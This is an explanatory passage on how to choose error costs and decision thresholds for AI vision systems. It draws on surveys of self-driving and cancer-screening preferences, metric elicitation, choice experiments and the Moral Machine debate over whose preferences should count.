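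They then counted the people the network overlooked at dangerous distances. A person counted as overlooked if the network labelled at most half of their pixels correctly. The two danger zones extended to 46.5 metres and 20.6 metres, which they took as the braking distances at 50 km/h and 30 km/h.

| Costs | Recall, people | Precision, people | Overlooked within 46.5 m | Overlooked within 20.6 m |
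|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (highest-probability rule) | 91.8% | 88.2% | 745 | 90 |
| Passenger group | 94.6% | 85.0% | 534 | 77 |
| Outside group | 93.7% | 86.2% | 607 | 82 |
| Men | 94.2% | 85.6% | 550 | 79 |
| Women | 94.0% | 86.0% | 599 | 81 |

The network found more people with every set of survey costs than with the highest-probability rule. With the passengers' costs, it overlooked 211 fewer people within the longer distance, a reduction of 28%. Within the shorter distance, it overlooked 13 fewer, a reduction of 14%, and the results for the four groups differed by only five people. The segmented images looked almost the same, except that the patches labelled as people were slightly larger.

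Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It gives the number of people within the longer distance as 2,394, but 745 is 31% of that, not the 18.9% printed beside it. The percentages imply a total of about 3,945, so the printed number is probably 3,942 with its digits in the wrong order. The text also gives the outside group the best overall overlap score of the survey groups, 82.3%, but the results table lists that score for the passengers and 81.1% for the outside group. The overlap scores for people don't match the recall and precision in the same table. Recall of 91.8% and precision of 88.2% imply an intersection over union of about 82%, but the table has 84.1%. Recall and precision are safer to use because they agree with the pixel counts that the researchers published separately.

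By those pixel counts, the network labelled about 1,019,000 more pixels as people with passenger costs than under the highest-probability rule. Only about 395,000 of these (39%) showed people, although overall precision fell by just 3.2 percentage points. The other 624,000 raised the number of pixels wrongly labelled as people by 36%. In a section on the industry's view, the paper describes the false positive rate as almost unchanged, which is true only when the errors are counted as a share of the vast number of pixels that show no people.

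The effect on driving is unclear, because nobody drove a car with these outputs, even in simulation. If the wrong pixels slightly thicken the outlines of real pedestrians, they hardly matter, but if they form separate phantom pedestrians, the car will brake for them. Likewise, a pedestrian may have moved from "overlooked" to "detected" because the network's share of correct pixels rose from 49% to 51%.

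Overall quality fell further than one would expect from the figures for people. Intersection over union, averaged over the classes, fell from 90.0% under the highest-probability rule to 81.6% with all participants' costs combined. Average precision fell from 94.0% to 85.3%, while average recall hardly changed.

### The reversal

The outside group rated missing a person as worse than the passengers did, yet the network using its costs missed 73 more people. The same happened with women and men. Chan and colleagues point to the costs of false alarms. High costs in the column for people make the rule readier to report a person, high costs in the row make it less ready, and the outside group's costs were generally higher in both. The published entries are:

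| Person confused with | Miss, passengers | Miss, outside | False alarm, passengers | False alarm, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 10^4.74 | 10^5.51 | 10^3.72 | 10^4.03 |
| Pavement | 10^3.42 | 10^3.99 | 10^3.00 | 10^3.04 |
| Fixed object | 10^3.51 | 10^3.56 | 10^3.05 | 10^3.16 |
| Sign | 10^3.51 | 10^3.70 | 10^3.41 | 10^3.40 |
| Vehicle | 10^3.18 | 10^3.14 | 10^3.18 | 10^3.50 |

This explanation is correct but incomplete. When averaged over the five rows in the same way as the survey's ratings, the outside group's costs were 2.0 times the passengers' for misses but only 1.4 times for false alarms, so its network should have reported more people. If road and person were the only two classes, the outside group's cost ratio would be 30 and the passengers' about 10, which gives thresholds of 3% and 9%. The lower threshold should also have made the outside group's network report more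 people, which is the opposite of what happened.

The row for vehicles does point the right way. Suppose the network gives a pixel a 60% chance of being a person and a 40% chance of being a vehicle. With passenger costs, the expected cost is 0.4 × 1,514 = 606 for reporting a person and 0.6 × 1,514 = 908 for reporting a vehicle, so the rule picks person. With outside costs, the expected cost is 0.4 × 3,162 = 1,265 for reporting a person and 0.6 × 1,380 = 828 for reporting a vehicle, so the rule picks vehicle, even though a person is more probable and is what this group seemed most anxious not to miss.

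The other classes explain the result for road. Take a pixel with a 95% chance of being road and 5% of being a person. With passenger costs, the expected cost is about 2,750 for reporting road and 4,990 for reporting a person, but only 1,030 for reporting a sign. The rule therefore reports a sign, even though the network gave that class no probability. Participants had rated mistaking either road or a person for a sign as fairly mild, so reporting a sign keeps the expected cost low whichever of the two the pixel is. As the probability of a person rises, the report with the lowest expected cost changes from road to sign at about 2%, from sign to vehicle at 49%, and from vehicle to person only at 64%. With outside costs, the last change comes at 78%.

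The next table shows the same calculation for each row of the matrix. It gives the lowest probability at which the rule reports a person when the only other real possibility is the class in the left column. This assumes that the rule works directly on the six groups.

| Other possibility | Passenger costs | Outside costs |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 64% | 78% |
| Pavement | 28% | 23% |
| Fixed object | 26% | 28% |
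| Sign | 44% | 38% |
| Vehicle | 50% | 70% |

The highest-probability rule would have 50% in every row. The low thresholds for pavement and fixed objects probably explain why all the survey costs raised recall, since pedestrians usually appear against pavements, walls and trees. The outside group's network needed a higher probability than the passengers' to report a person rather than a road or vehicle, but a lower one to report a person rather than pavement or a sign. The overall effect depends on what the network tends to confuse people with, which Chan and colleagues don't report. Vehicles are a plausible candidate, because parked cars partly hide pedestrians, and cyclists sit on bicycles, which this survey counts as vehicles. The threshold against vehicles also rises in the same order as the number of people each group's network overlooked: 50% and 534 for passengers, 54% and 550 for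 men, 62% and 599 for women, and 70% and 607 for the outside group. That could be a coincidence, since there are only four groups and two of them consist largely of the same people as the other two.

The low penalty for wrongly reporting "sign" may also explain part of the fall in overall quality. Signs fill few pixels, so mislabelling a small amount of road as signs would sharply lower the precision for signs, and the average gives signs the same weight as road.

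Whether the reversal is a failure depends on how the missed people were labelled. Pedestrians labelled as vehicles and pedestrians labelled as road count equally in the total of overlooked people, but the outside group's average rating for the second error is more than 200 times its average for the first. This distinction is reasonable because a car would normally avoid hitting a vehicle too. If the network's probabilities are calibrated, the outside group's matrix produces the lowest expected harm by that group's own ratings, and the passengers' matrix can at best equal it. The output of the network that overlooked 607 people may therefore have accurately reflected the outside group's ratings. A table of what each overlooked person was mistaken for would help to settle this.

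But a system can follow people's ratings without doing what they want. Participants rated one confusion at a time, and they are unlikely to have wanted doubtful stretches of road labelled as traffic signs. Chan and colleagues think that participants who gave high costs all round wanted more cautious driving and probably didn't foresee that their ratings could make the system miss more people.

### How hard the task was

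At the end of the survey, 412 participants rated its difficulty on a scale from 1 (very simple) through 3 (challenging) to 5 (extremely complicated). The average was 3.04. Some commented that a rating involved too many details, or that they understood some questions only after answering them several times. One wrote, "I struggled to empathize with an AI."

Chan and colleagues discuss these comments in terms of cognitive load, a task's demand on working memory. Part of the load came from the subject, since each question required participants to imagine the consequences of five mistakes. The rest came from the unfamiliar sliders and units. People whose working memory is overloaded tend to use rules of thumb, such as setting every slider high when a person is in the picture.

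The comments also show that participants were predicting what the car would do as well as judging the harm of the error. One reasoned that confusing one kind of object with another matters less because the car should swerve either way, which is an assumption about the driving software. Because the photographs were still, participants largely had to imagine speed, distance and what the car would do next.

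Several participants had trouble with the scale, and one suggested school grades or marks from 1 to 10. The researchers had chosen powers of ten to suit the network, because its output changed gradually only with costs of that size. It isn't clear that participants treated each step as ten times as serious as the last. "Fairly harmless" is an odd description of something 100 times as serious as the reference mistake, and a participant guided by the words or by the slider's position was in effect giving a grade from 0 to 6.

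The numbers assigned to the slider positions greatly affect the results. Suppose the seven positions had stood for 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and everyone had left the sliders in the same places. The cost ratio for road and person would have been 2 instead of 10 for the passengers, and 2.8 instead of 30 for the outside group. With only those two classes, the threshold would have been 33% instead of 9% for the passengers, and 26% instead of 3% for the outside group. People might have moved the sliders if they had seen smaller numbers, but the survey did not test a second scale.

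The comparison between the two points of view also had a flaw. Both groups saw the same photographs, taken from a car. The passenger group could look at the picture as it was, but the outside group had to work out how the scene would look from the street, with only a line of text asking them to imagine standing there. If some of them did not do this, the two groups' answers would be more alike, and following the instruction could have a larger effect than the survey found.

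Inattention is another possible source of noise. *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (2025) also assigned people at random to imagine being a passenger or a pedestrian, and 15 of its 131 participants failed a question that checked whether they were paying attention. Chan and colleagues describe no such check.

The participants also did not represent the public. They were volunteers, probably with more interest in self-driving cars than most people. About 93% of those who gave their age were under 30, and 85% had a driving licence. Random assignment still makes the comparison between passengers and outside road users fair within this sample, but the averages come from mostly young volunteers. Even a representative sample would leave open the ethical question of whether its averages should decide what a car reports.

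### Showing people the consequences

Chan and colleagues propose showing participants the effects of their answers. For each set of costs, they had already drawn an overhead map of where the network overlooked people in front of the car, and charts of its precision. A participant could set the sliders, look at the map, and change the ratings if the result was not what they wanted. Someone in the outside group who saw that higher ratings had led to more missed people could lower the cost of false alarms. The researchers also suggest drawing pictures from the participant's assigned point of view, and replacing photographs with moving scenes in a simulator.

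Feedback of this kind would expose the reversal and the stray traffic signs at once. It would also change what the answers mean, because the map depends on the network as well as the costs. With the same ratings, a better network would overlook fewer people. Participants who adjust their sliders until one network's map looks acceptable are partly correcting for that network's weaknesses, so their costs may not suit another network. The map would also need to show what each person was mistaken for. Otherwise, participants would be judging by a count that ignores the distinctions they had just drawn.

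A more modest change would be to put a miss and a false alarm on the same screen and ask which is worse.

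## Asking people to choose between sets of errors

Asking people whether a miss or a false alarm is worse doesn't show how much worse they think it is. Nearly everyone will pick the miss, but they might consider it 2 or 2,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Asking them to choose between different numbers of each error narrows the range. Someone who would accept five false alarms to prevent one miss, but would refuse ten, considers a miss between 5 and 10 times as bad as a false alarm, and doesn't have to estimate that ratio directly.

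*Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual reason for asking people to choose rather than rate, which is that they are often inaccurate when they rate something on an absolute scale. A choice needs no unit, whereas the German slider survey asked people to place each error on a scale from 1 to 1,000,000. Choices between whole systems also show people how many errors of each kind each system would make.

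Each choice between sets of errors gives little information. Metric elicitation deals with this by using a person's earlier answers to pick the next question. Discrete choice experiments instead pool hundreds of people's answers to a fixed set of questions.

### Searching for one person's threshold

Metric elicitation starts with a trained model that gives each case a probability, such as the chance that a patient has cancer. Each threshold on that probability gives a different classifier, with its own counts of misses and false alarms. A person sees the counts for two thresholds and picks the classifier they prefer.

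Hiranandani and colleagues assume that the person's preferences follow a linear metric, which for two classes is

score = a × TN + (1 − a) × TP

where TP is the share of all cases that are correctly reported as cancer, TN is the share correctly cleared, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. One more true positive is one fewer miss, so 1 − a is the cost of a miss and a is the cost of a false alarm. The cost ratio is therefore (1 − a)/a, and the best threshold is a itself. Finding the threshold that a person likes best is enough to find their costs.

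With a linear metric, a person's liking for the classifiers rises to a single peak as the threshold increases, then falls. A binary search can find this peak by repeatedly discarding half of the range. In each round, the search divides the current range into quarters and the person makes four comparisons between neighbouring thresholds. For a doctor with a cost ratio of 9, the peak is at a threshold of 10%.

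| Round | Thresholds compared | Liked best | Range kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% | 25% | 0–50% |
| 2 | 0%, 12.5%, 25%, 37.5%, 50% | 12.5% | 0–25% |
| 3 | 0%, 6.3%, 12.5%, 18.8%, 25% | 12.5% | 6.3–18.8% |
| 4 | 6.3%, 9.4%, 12.5%, 15.6%, 18.8% | 9.4% | 6.3–12.5% |
| 5 | 6.3%, 7.8%, 9.4%, 10.9%, 12.5% | 9.4% | 7.8–10.9% |

The search stops when the range is narrower than a chosen tolerance and returns the midpoint. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, it returned 9.4%, a cost ratio of 9.7, after 20 comparisons. Each further halving of the range takes four more comparisons, so a tolerance of 0.1 points would take 40. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method can make the number of comparisons grow more slowly as the tolerance shrinks.

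Linearity means that ten misses are exactly ten times as bad as one. Someone who would tolerate three missed cancers in a hundred patients but reject any system with four does not weigh errors linearly. The search can still find their favourite threshold, because it requires only that their preferences have a single peak, but the ratio then describes their trade-off at that threshold and may be wrong at others. Hiranandani and colleagues also extend the method to scores that divide one linear formula by another, such as intersection over union.

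Converting a threshold to a cost ratio also requires the model's probabilities to be calibrated. If a person prefers a threshold of 5%, the formula gives a ratio of 19. But if 20% of the patients to whom the model gives 5% actually have cancer, the person's real ratio is only 4. The person chose sensibly from the error counts, so the wrong ratio comes from the conversion.

Having more classes requires many more questions. At 20 comparisons for each ratio, the 342 possible confusions between 19 street classes would require almost 7,000 comparisons. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (Hiranandani, 2021) covers problems with many classes and includes a quicker method for people whose preferences depend on only a few of the possible quantities.

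### Ten people and a cancer test

Hiranandani and colleagues worked with an idealised respondent. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) reported the first test with real people in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*. The task was to diagnose breast cancer from nine measurements per patient, not from images. They trained a simple statistical model on half of 699 patient records and used the other half to count its errors at each threshold. Ten university-educated people aged 25 to 28 then compared pairs of results on a web page that showed the errors per 100 patients as a flow chart and a bar chart.

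After the search ended, participants went on to fifteen random comparisons without being told that anything had changed. Ali and colleagues checked how often the weights from the search predicted these answers.

| Weight on false alarms | Weight on misses | Cost ratio | Participants | Agreement on the 15 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 0.969 | 31 | 2 | 87%, 100% |
| 0.125 | 0.875 | 7 | 3 | 87%, 93%, 93% |
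| 0.141 | 0.859 | 6.1 | 3 | 87%, 100%, 100% |
| 0.328 | 0.672 | 2.0 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.359 | 0.641 | 1.8 | 1 | 87% |

The average agreement was 91%, but the study has no baseline to compare it with, as Ali and colleagues acknowledge. Guessing would score 50%. A fairer baseline would be a single ratio of 7 applied to everyone, which might do nearly as well, since six of the ten people had ratios of 6 or 7 and many random pairs are easy. For example, anyone who thinks misses are worse will probably prefer a threshold of 30% to one of 90%. Without comparing against a single ratio, the study doesn't show that searching for each person's own ratio is worth 20 questions.

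The ratios are also less precise than they appear. The tolerance applies to the threshold, and at low thresholds a small step changes the ratio a lot. The final range was 6.1 to 8.1 for participants with a ratio of 7, but 20 to 63 for those with a ratio of 31. The procedure could not have returned anything above 63, so it could not have measured the ratio of a doctor who held the 99 to 1 that Autor and colleagues use for pneumonia. Safety work mostly concerns high ratios, so a search with even steps in the logarithm of the ratio would suit it better.

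Mistaken answers are another risk. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that the method can withstand some noise in the answers, but the search never returns to a discarded half of the range, so a mistake in the first round can't be undone. With only about 350 test patients, neighbouring thresholds in the last rounds may also differ by a handful of people, which would make the answer nearly random.

In interviews afterwards, all ten participants knew which kind of error they thought worse, but none could say with full confidence how many times worse. They agreed that comparing was easier than stating a ratio. Ali and colleagues take this as support for the method, but we would equally expect these answers from people who have no settled ratio, in which case the search would produce a number they did not already have in mind. Repeating the search with the same people a month later would help to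 show which explanation is right. Participants also wanted to know how each error would affect the patient, which the study had not told them.

### How a discrete choice experiment produces a ratio

Health economists have long used discrete choice experiments to learn what people want from services that don't yet exist. The researcher describes each option by a few attributes, such as the number of missed cancers, and gives each attribute several levels, such as 1, 10, 20 or 50. The researcher then uses a statistical design to pick a small set of combinations that force people to accept a worse level of one attribute to get a better level of another. Respondents choose an option in each question, often with "neither" as a third possibility.

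*Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening* (Dennison, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with 1,018 UK adults. It concerns screening in general, for an unnamed cancer, and does not mention AI. Each of nine questions offered a choice between two screening programmes and no screening. The questions gave the numbers of cancers diagnosed, cancer deaths, misses, false alarms and overdiagnoses (cancers that would never have caused illness if left alone) for 1,000 people screened over a lifetime.

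The usual analysis is a logit model. It gives each option a value

V = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

where each x is the level of an attribute and each β is a coefficient for how much one unit of it adds or takes away. The probability that someone chooses option A over option B is then

P(A) = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B))

and a computer finds the coefficients that best fit the recorded choices. Equal values give a 50% chance of choosing either option, and a larger gap makes the choice more predictable.

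Dennison and colleagues estimated −0.022 for each miss and −0.002 for each false alarm. Suppose two programmes are alike except that one misses 10 fewer cancers and causes 50 more false alarms. Its value is higher by 10 × 0.022 − 50 × 0.002 = 0.12, so the model expects 53% of people to choose it. With 110 more false alarms the gains and losses cancel, and people should split evenly. One miss is therefore worth 11 false alarms. In general,

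cost ratio = coefficient for a miss / coefficient for a false alarm

provided that both count cases in the same population.

Rounding makes the figure of 11 uncertain, because a value reported as −0.002 could be anything from −0.0015 to −0.0025. The importance scores in the same paper, which multiply each coefficient by the full range of its attribute, allow a better estimate. Working backwards from them gives a ratio of 9.5 for the 414 people recruited through a health-research network and 12.4 for the 604 recruited through a paid survey panel. The corresponding thresholds are 9.5% and 7.5%.

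Importance scores are easy to misread on their own. In the health-research sample, false alarms scored slightly higher than misses (22.6% against 21.4%), even though each miss counted nine and a half times as much as each false alarm. This is because the survey's figures went up to 500 false alarms but only 50 misses.

### What women and doctors want from AI that reads mammograms

Several choice experiments concern AI that reads medical images. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 choice experiments on AI in health care, including studies of AI for skin cancer, eye disease and breast cancer. In *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025) asked 802 Australians eligible for breast screening to choose between options that differed in the AI's role, its accuracy, who owned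 it, how well its training data represented women, how patients' data were used, and the wait for results.

The survey measured women's preferences about AI in days of waiting for results. Replacing one of the two human readers with AI had a coefficient of −0.300 and each day of waiting had one of −0.030, so women would accept the replacement if results came 10 days sooner. For women to accept AI reading the scans alone, results would have to come 39 days sooner, which is impossible when the current wait is 14 days. The survey can't be used to estimate how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, because it described accuracy only by the share of radiologists that the AI outperformed. It did this so that respondents wouldn't have to consider the difference between the two errors.

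Woode, De Silva Perera and colleagues (2025) treated missed cancers and false alarms as separate errors when they surveyed 2,063 Australian women for *Preferences for the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening*. The women strongly preferred fewer missed cancers, and also wanted fewer false alarms. They preferred a radiologist and AI reading together to two radiologists or AI alone. In early results from the University of Aberdeen's *User Preferences for the Use of AI in the National Breast Screening Programme*, false alarms had little influence on women's choices, suggesting less concern about them than in the Australian survey.

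Radiologists may see it differently. In *Radiologist preferences for artificial intelligence-based decision support during screening mammography interpretation*, 66 US radiologists were more interested in AI when it balanced the two kinds of error.

*Using Health Economics Tools to Enhance the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence-Based Diagnostics*, a doctoral thesis (Hendrix, 2020), reports how 91 US doctors and nurse practitioners who refer women for mammograms chose between AI systems. The systems missed 6%, 11% or 15% of cancers and gave false alarms to 6%, 11% or 15% of women without cancer. Cutting misses from 15% to 6% raised a system's estimated value to respondents by 2.68, while the same cut in false alarms raised it by 1.68. These figures imply that a percentage point of misses mattered 1.6 times as much to respondents as a percentage point of false alarms.

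That isn't yet a cost ratio, because few of the women screened have cancer. Pearce and colleagues told their respondents that of 10,000 women screened, about 60 are diagnosed with cancer and another eight or nine are diagnosed within two years of an all-clear. That makes roughly 69 cancers. One percentage point of misses is then 0.69 women and one point of false alarms is 99 women, 144 times as many. The cost ratio is 1.6 × 144, or about 230. (The prevalence is Australian and the respondents were American, so this is only a rough figure.)

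The coefficients also test the assumption that every error of one kind matters equally. Cutting false alarms from 15% to 11% was worth 0.28 per percentage point, but cutting them further to 6% was worth only 0.11. Respondents had read in the survey that the average US radiologist has a false-alarm rate of 11%. They may have wanted the AI to match that rate and cared less about improvements beyond it, a preference that a linear metric can't represent.

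### The same question, very different ratios

*Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* (Hall, Spencer and colleagues, 2025) gives a third estimate, though it too is about screening and not AI. The estimate comes from 250 women in England and Wales who answered questions about hypothetical tests. To avoid one death, they would accept 2.59 misses or 205 false alarms, which makes one miss as bad as about 79 false alarms.

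The ratio is around 10 in one survey, 79 in another and 230 in a third. The surveys differ in their diseases, respondents, time periods and descriptions. For example, Hall and colleagues told the women that about 3% of false alarms lead to unnecessary surgery. The range of numbers on the screen may also account for part of the gap. A respondent who noticed only whether a figure was near the good or the bad end of its range would appear to have a ratio equal to one range divided by the other.

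| Survey | Misses shown per 10,000 people | False alarms shown per 10,000 people | Ratio of the two ranges | Cost ratio from the choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed cancer, UK | 10–500 | 2,000–5,000 | 6 | 9.5 and 12.4 |
| Ovarian cancer, England and Wales | 3–20 | 1,000–4,000 | 176 | 79 |
| AI reading mammograms, US | about 4–10 | about 600–1,500 | 144 | about 230 |

The choices don't simply reproduce the ranges, but the survey with by far the lowest ratio of ranges also produced by far the lowest cost ratio. The three surveys differ in too many other ways to show whether the ranges caused this. A team that plans to set a threshold from such a survey should first test for the effect by giving two random halves of one sample different ranges, because a cost ratio of 10 puts the threshold at 9%, while a ratio of 230 puts it at 0.4%.

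The UK and ovarian ratios also leave out some of the harm. Both surveys listed deaths separately, so the coefficient for a miss covers the delay and false reassurance but not necessarily a death that follows. Respondents in the UK panel sample weighted one death as heavily as 12.5 misses. If one miss in ten led to an additional death, the full harm of a miss would be 2.25 times its coefficient (1 + 0.1 × 12.5), and the cost ratio would rise from 12 to 28. This calculation counts some deaths twice if respondents already had deaths in mind when they read about misses, which they may have.

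Listing the outcomes separately suits vision systems because people can judge the outcomes and engineers can calculate which errors lead to them. A survey about driving could describe two cars by how many pedestrian collisions and needless emergency stops each has per million kilometres. Serious collisions are rare, though, and people find small risks hard to compare. In tests with 50 women, Hall and colleagues tried four ways of presenting small risks before choosing a branching diagram.

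### People who will not trade

Both methods assume that enough extra false alarms would eventually outweigh one fewer miss, but many respondents don't behave that way. Dennison and colleagues used a latent class model, which assumes that a sample contains several groups, each with its own coefficients, and estimates those coefficients and each person's likely group together. They found three groups in each sample. About two-thirds of respondents belonged to a group that wanted screening almost regardless of the numbers. The model estimated a probability of more than 92% in one sample and 76% in the other that this group would choose a programme that prevented no cancers or deaths but still caused false alarms and overdiagnoses. Only about a quarter of respondents weighed benefits against harms in the way these methods require. The remaining 8–10% showed no clear pattern.

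Refusal can also go the other way. In the ovarian survey, 109 of the 250 women turned down screening at least once. These women turned it down 929 times, an average of 8.5 times each in 12 questions. Hall and colleagues report this as 10% of choices, but they divided by the 9,000 options displayed instead of the 3,000 questions asked, so the correct share is 31%.

Among the Australians Pearce and colleagues surveyed, 12% said they would not take part in screening under any of the AI programmes they had picked. One of the study's three groups, with 18% of the sample, had a coefficient of −19.4 for AI owned by an international company, which means that hardly anyone in the group would choose such a programme, however accurate it was. The group's coefficient for accuracy was negative, which taken literally means that its members preferred a less accurate AI. More likely, they chose based on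 ownership and paid little attention to the rest, so their answers can't show how much they value accuracy.

Health professionals seem more willing to make trade-offs. Of the 91 in Hendrix's survey, four always chose the radiologist without AI, two always chose the system with fewer misses and one always chose the system with fewer false alarms. They still weighed the attributes differently. In the published version, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2021), Hendrix, Hauber and colleagues put 41% of them in a group for whom misses mattered most, 24% in one that wanted a radiologist to confirm every image, and 35% in one that gave most attributes similar weight. With the thesis's coefficients and the same prevalence as before, the cost ratios are about 340 for the first group, 130 for the second and 200 for the third.

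Someone who always picks the option with fewer misses reveals only a lower limit on how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. If they accept 300 extra false alarms to avoid nine misses, their ratio is at least 33, but it could be 50 or 50,000. The logit model still includes them in its average as though they had given an exact ratio. A designer cannot treat their ratio as unlimited either, because that would put the threshold at zero. More probably, the survey did not offer enough extra false alarms to change their choice, or they were using a rule of thumb.

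Some evidence supports the rule of thumb. In the UK study, 80% of one sample and 63% of the other found the task difficult. Only about half of respondents said they had considered every attribute, and half said they had used the number of false alarms. Dennison and colleagues began with three true-or-false questions to check understanding, but removed them because people found them intimidating and gave up. Members of the public who advised on the design had wanted the harms left out of the survey.

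### Wording, and choices with nothing at stake

Answers also depend on what people read beforehand. Woode and colleagues gave a randomly chosen half of their respondents extra information about the possible benefits of AI, and that half had a significantly stronger preference for a radiologist with AI over two radiologists. In a later summary, *AI and breast screening* (2026), Woode, De Silva Perera and colleagues add that the informed women were also less likely to avoid screening. Because the extra text covered only benefits, the experiment doesn't show whether information makes preferences better founded or just moves them towards what the text favours. A third group that read about the risks would have helped to tell these apart.

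The same facts can be presented in different ways. Dennison and colleagues point out that screening leaflets tend to compare the benefits of a lifetime of screening with the harms of a single test, which makes the harms look smaller. Their survey gave lifetime figures for both.

People may also answer a survey differently from how they would act, because their survey choices have no consequences. Economists call this hypothetical bias. Dennison and colleagues compared the uptake their model predicted with real uptake in England.

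| Screening programme | Predicted from the choices | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Colorectal | 78–87% | 72% |
| Cervical | 46–58% | 68% |
| Breast | 9–50% | 70% |

The model even gets the order wrong, putting breast screening well below cervical screening. Dennison and colleagues note that real decisions also depend on things the survey left out, such as trust in the health service, and that some of the figures for real programmes lay outside the ranges they tested. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which other choice experiments did better, correctly predicting more than 93% of real choices.

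A survey can predict uptake poorly and still correctly estimate how much worse people consider a miss than a false alarm. That estimate is the ratio of two coefficients, so if people are simply more decisive in a survey than in life, both coefficients grow by the same factor and the ratio doesn't change. The ratio is wrong only if the survey distorts concern about misses and false alarms by different amounts, for example because worrying about missed cancers seems more responsible than worrying about needless tests. Comparing predicted with actual uptake can't show whether this has happened.

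These methods are also limited by how inconsistently people answer. Pearce and colleagues repeated one question within their survey, and only 74% of respondents gave the same answer both times. A metric elicitation search run on people like these would often discard the wrong half of the range. A choice experiment can average the inconsistencies over hundreds of respondents, but the ratio it produces may not describe any of them.

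## Deciding whose preferences count

How bad an error is depends on who is judging. Suppose a car's passengers consider missing a person 10 times as bad as a false alarm, while pedestrians consider it 100 times as bad. The car should then report a person at a probability above 9% by the passengers' judgement, or above 1% by the pedestrians'. If the network gives a 5% probability that a shape at the kerb is a person, the car ignores the shape under the passengers' threshold but reports a person under the pedestrians'. More careful questioning would only confirm that the two groups disagree, so someone must decide whose judgement the car will use.

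Six groups have some claim to decide how much weight each error gets: the general public, the people exposed to the risk, the user or passenger, experts in the field, the manufacturer, and regulators acting under law.

### The general public and the Moral Machine

Automated cars can't prevent accidents if people refuse to buy them or share the roads with them. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) therefore argue in *The Moral Machine experiment* that agreement among ethicists would be useless if citizens rejected the result. To consult the public, they launched a website in June 2016 that showed a driverless car whose brakes had failed. The car would kill one group of characters if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. About 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

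The scenarios varied nine factors. Six described the characters: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three were whether the car swerved, whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, which estimates the effect of one factor by averaging over all the others. The probability of sparing the young was 0.49 higher than that of sparing the old, so people chose the young about three times in four. This figure measures how often people preferred the young, not how much more they valued them, so it could not serve as the penalty for an error.

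Visitors also strongly preferred sparing humans over animals and more lives over fewer. They only weakly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers and staying on course. Some preferences varied in strength between countries. For example, the preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a broadly eastern group of countries than elsewhere.

Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the website's visitors were volunteers and may not represent their countries. A more basic limitation for setting error costs is that visitors knew for certain who each character was and who would die, whereas a vision system needs a cost matrix because it can't be certain of either.

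Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, object that visitors had no way to ask for equal treatment. They asked 2,352 people in the US and the UK simplified versions of the questions, and gave a randomly chosen half of them a third option, to treat both groups equally. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those offered equal treatment chose it.

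Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, point out that the first two options used the word "kill" but the third did not. When Bigman and Gray reworded the third option in another study, support for it fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, although 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender. The reply also reports answers from 585,531 visitors to the original website, who set sliders on which the midpoint meant equal treatment. The midpoint was the most common choice for gender, fitness and social status, but most people favoured the young. Each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's earlier choices, which may have pulled the answers towards those choices.

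Part of this dispute does not arise with the usual matrix for street scenes. Its classes include "person" but not "woman" or "executive", so the penalty for missing anyone on foot is the same (although the network may still detect some people less reliably than others). But the experiments show that even a very large survey can miss a widely held view if its questions do not let people express it.

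Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, show that averaging the public's preferences can give a minority less than its proportional say. Chan and colleagues add that a group could distort a survey by deliberately giving false answers.

### Whether a survey can settle what is right

Several critics deny that people's preferences can show what a car ought to do. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) questions whether any method of combining preferences can avoid the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of deriving a moral conclusion from facts alone. *The Immoral Machine* (2019) attacks the plan to find out what "public morality" prefers and program cars to match. Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) conclude, in the words of their title, that the *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*. Awad and colleagues claim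 less than these critics suggest, since they write that public preferences need not be the main arbiter of policy.

The usual reply, which Chan and colleagues also make, is that every system has error costs, whether or not anyone chose them. If a team consults nobody because it thinks surveys can't settle ethics, and keeps the highest-probability rule, its cost ratio is 1. That treats mistaking a person for road as no worse than mistaking road for a person, which hardly anyone would defend.

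This reply shows that somebody should choose the costs, but not that it should be the public. The objection is no reason to prefer engineers, radiologists or ministers, though. Their preferences are facts too, so if facts about preferences can't justify a cost matrix, theirs can't. The objection is a reason to ask whoever sets the costs to give reasons for them.

Surveys provide better evidence when people describe harm they have experienced themselves. A woman who has waited two weeks for a second mammogram after a false alarm knows how bad the wait was, so her rating is evidence of the size of the harm. Whether sparing many women that wait would justify missing one more cancer is a moral question, and surveys can only collect opinions on it.

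### How error costs differ from trolley problems

The Moral Machine's scenarios are versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people and someone could pull a lever to send it towards one person instead. The person at the lever can see the people on both tracks and knows what will happen to them. A designer, however, sets a cost ratio before the journey begins, and it applies to every image from every car. The ratio only changes how probable something must be before the system reports it.

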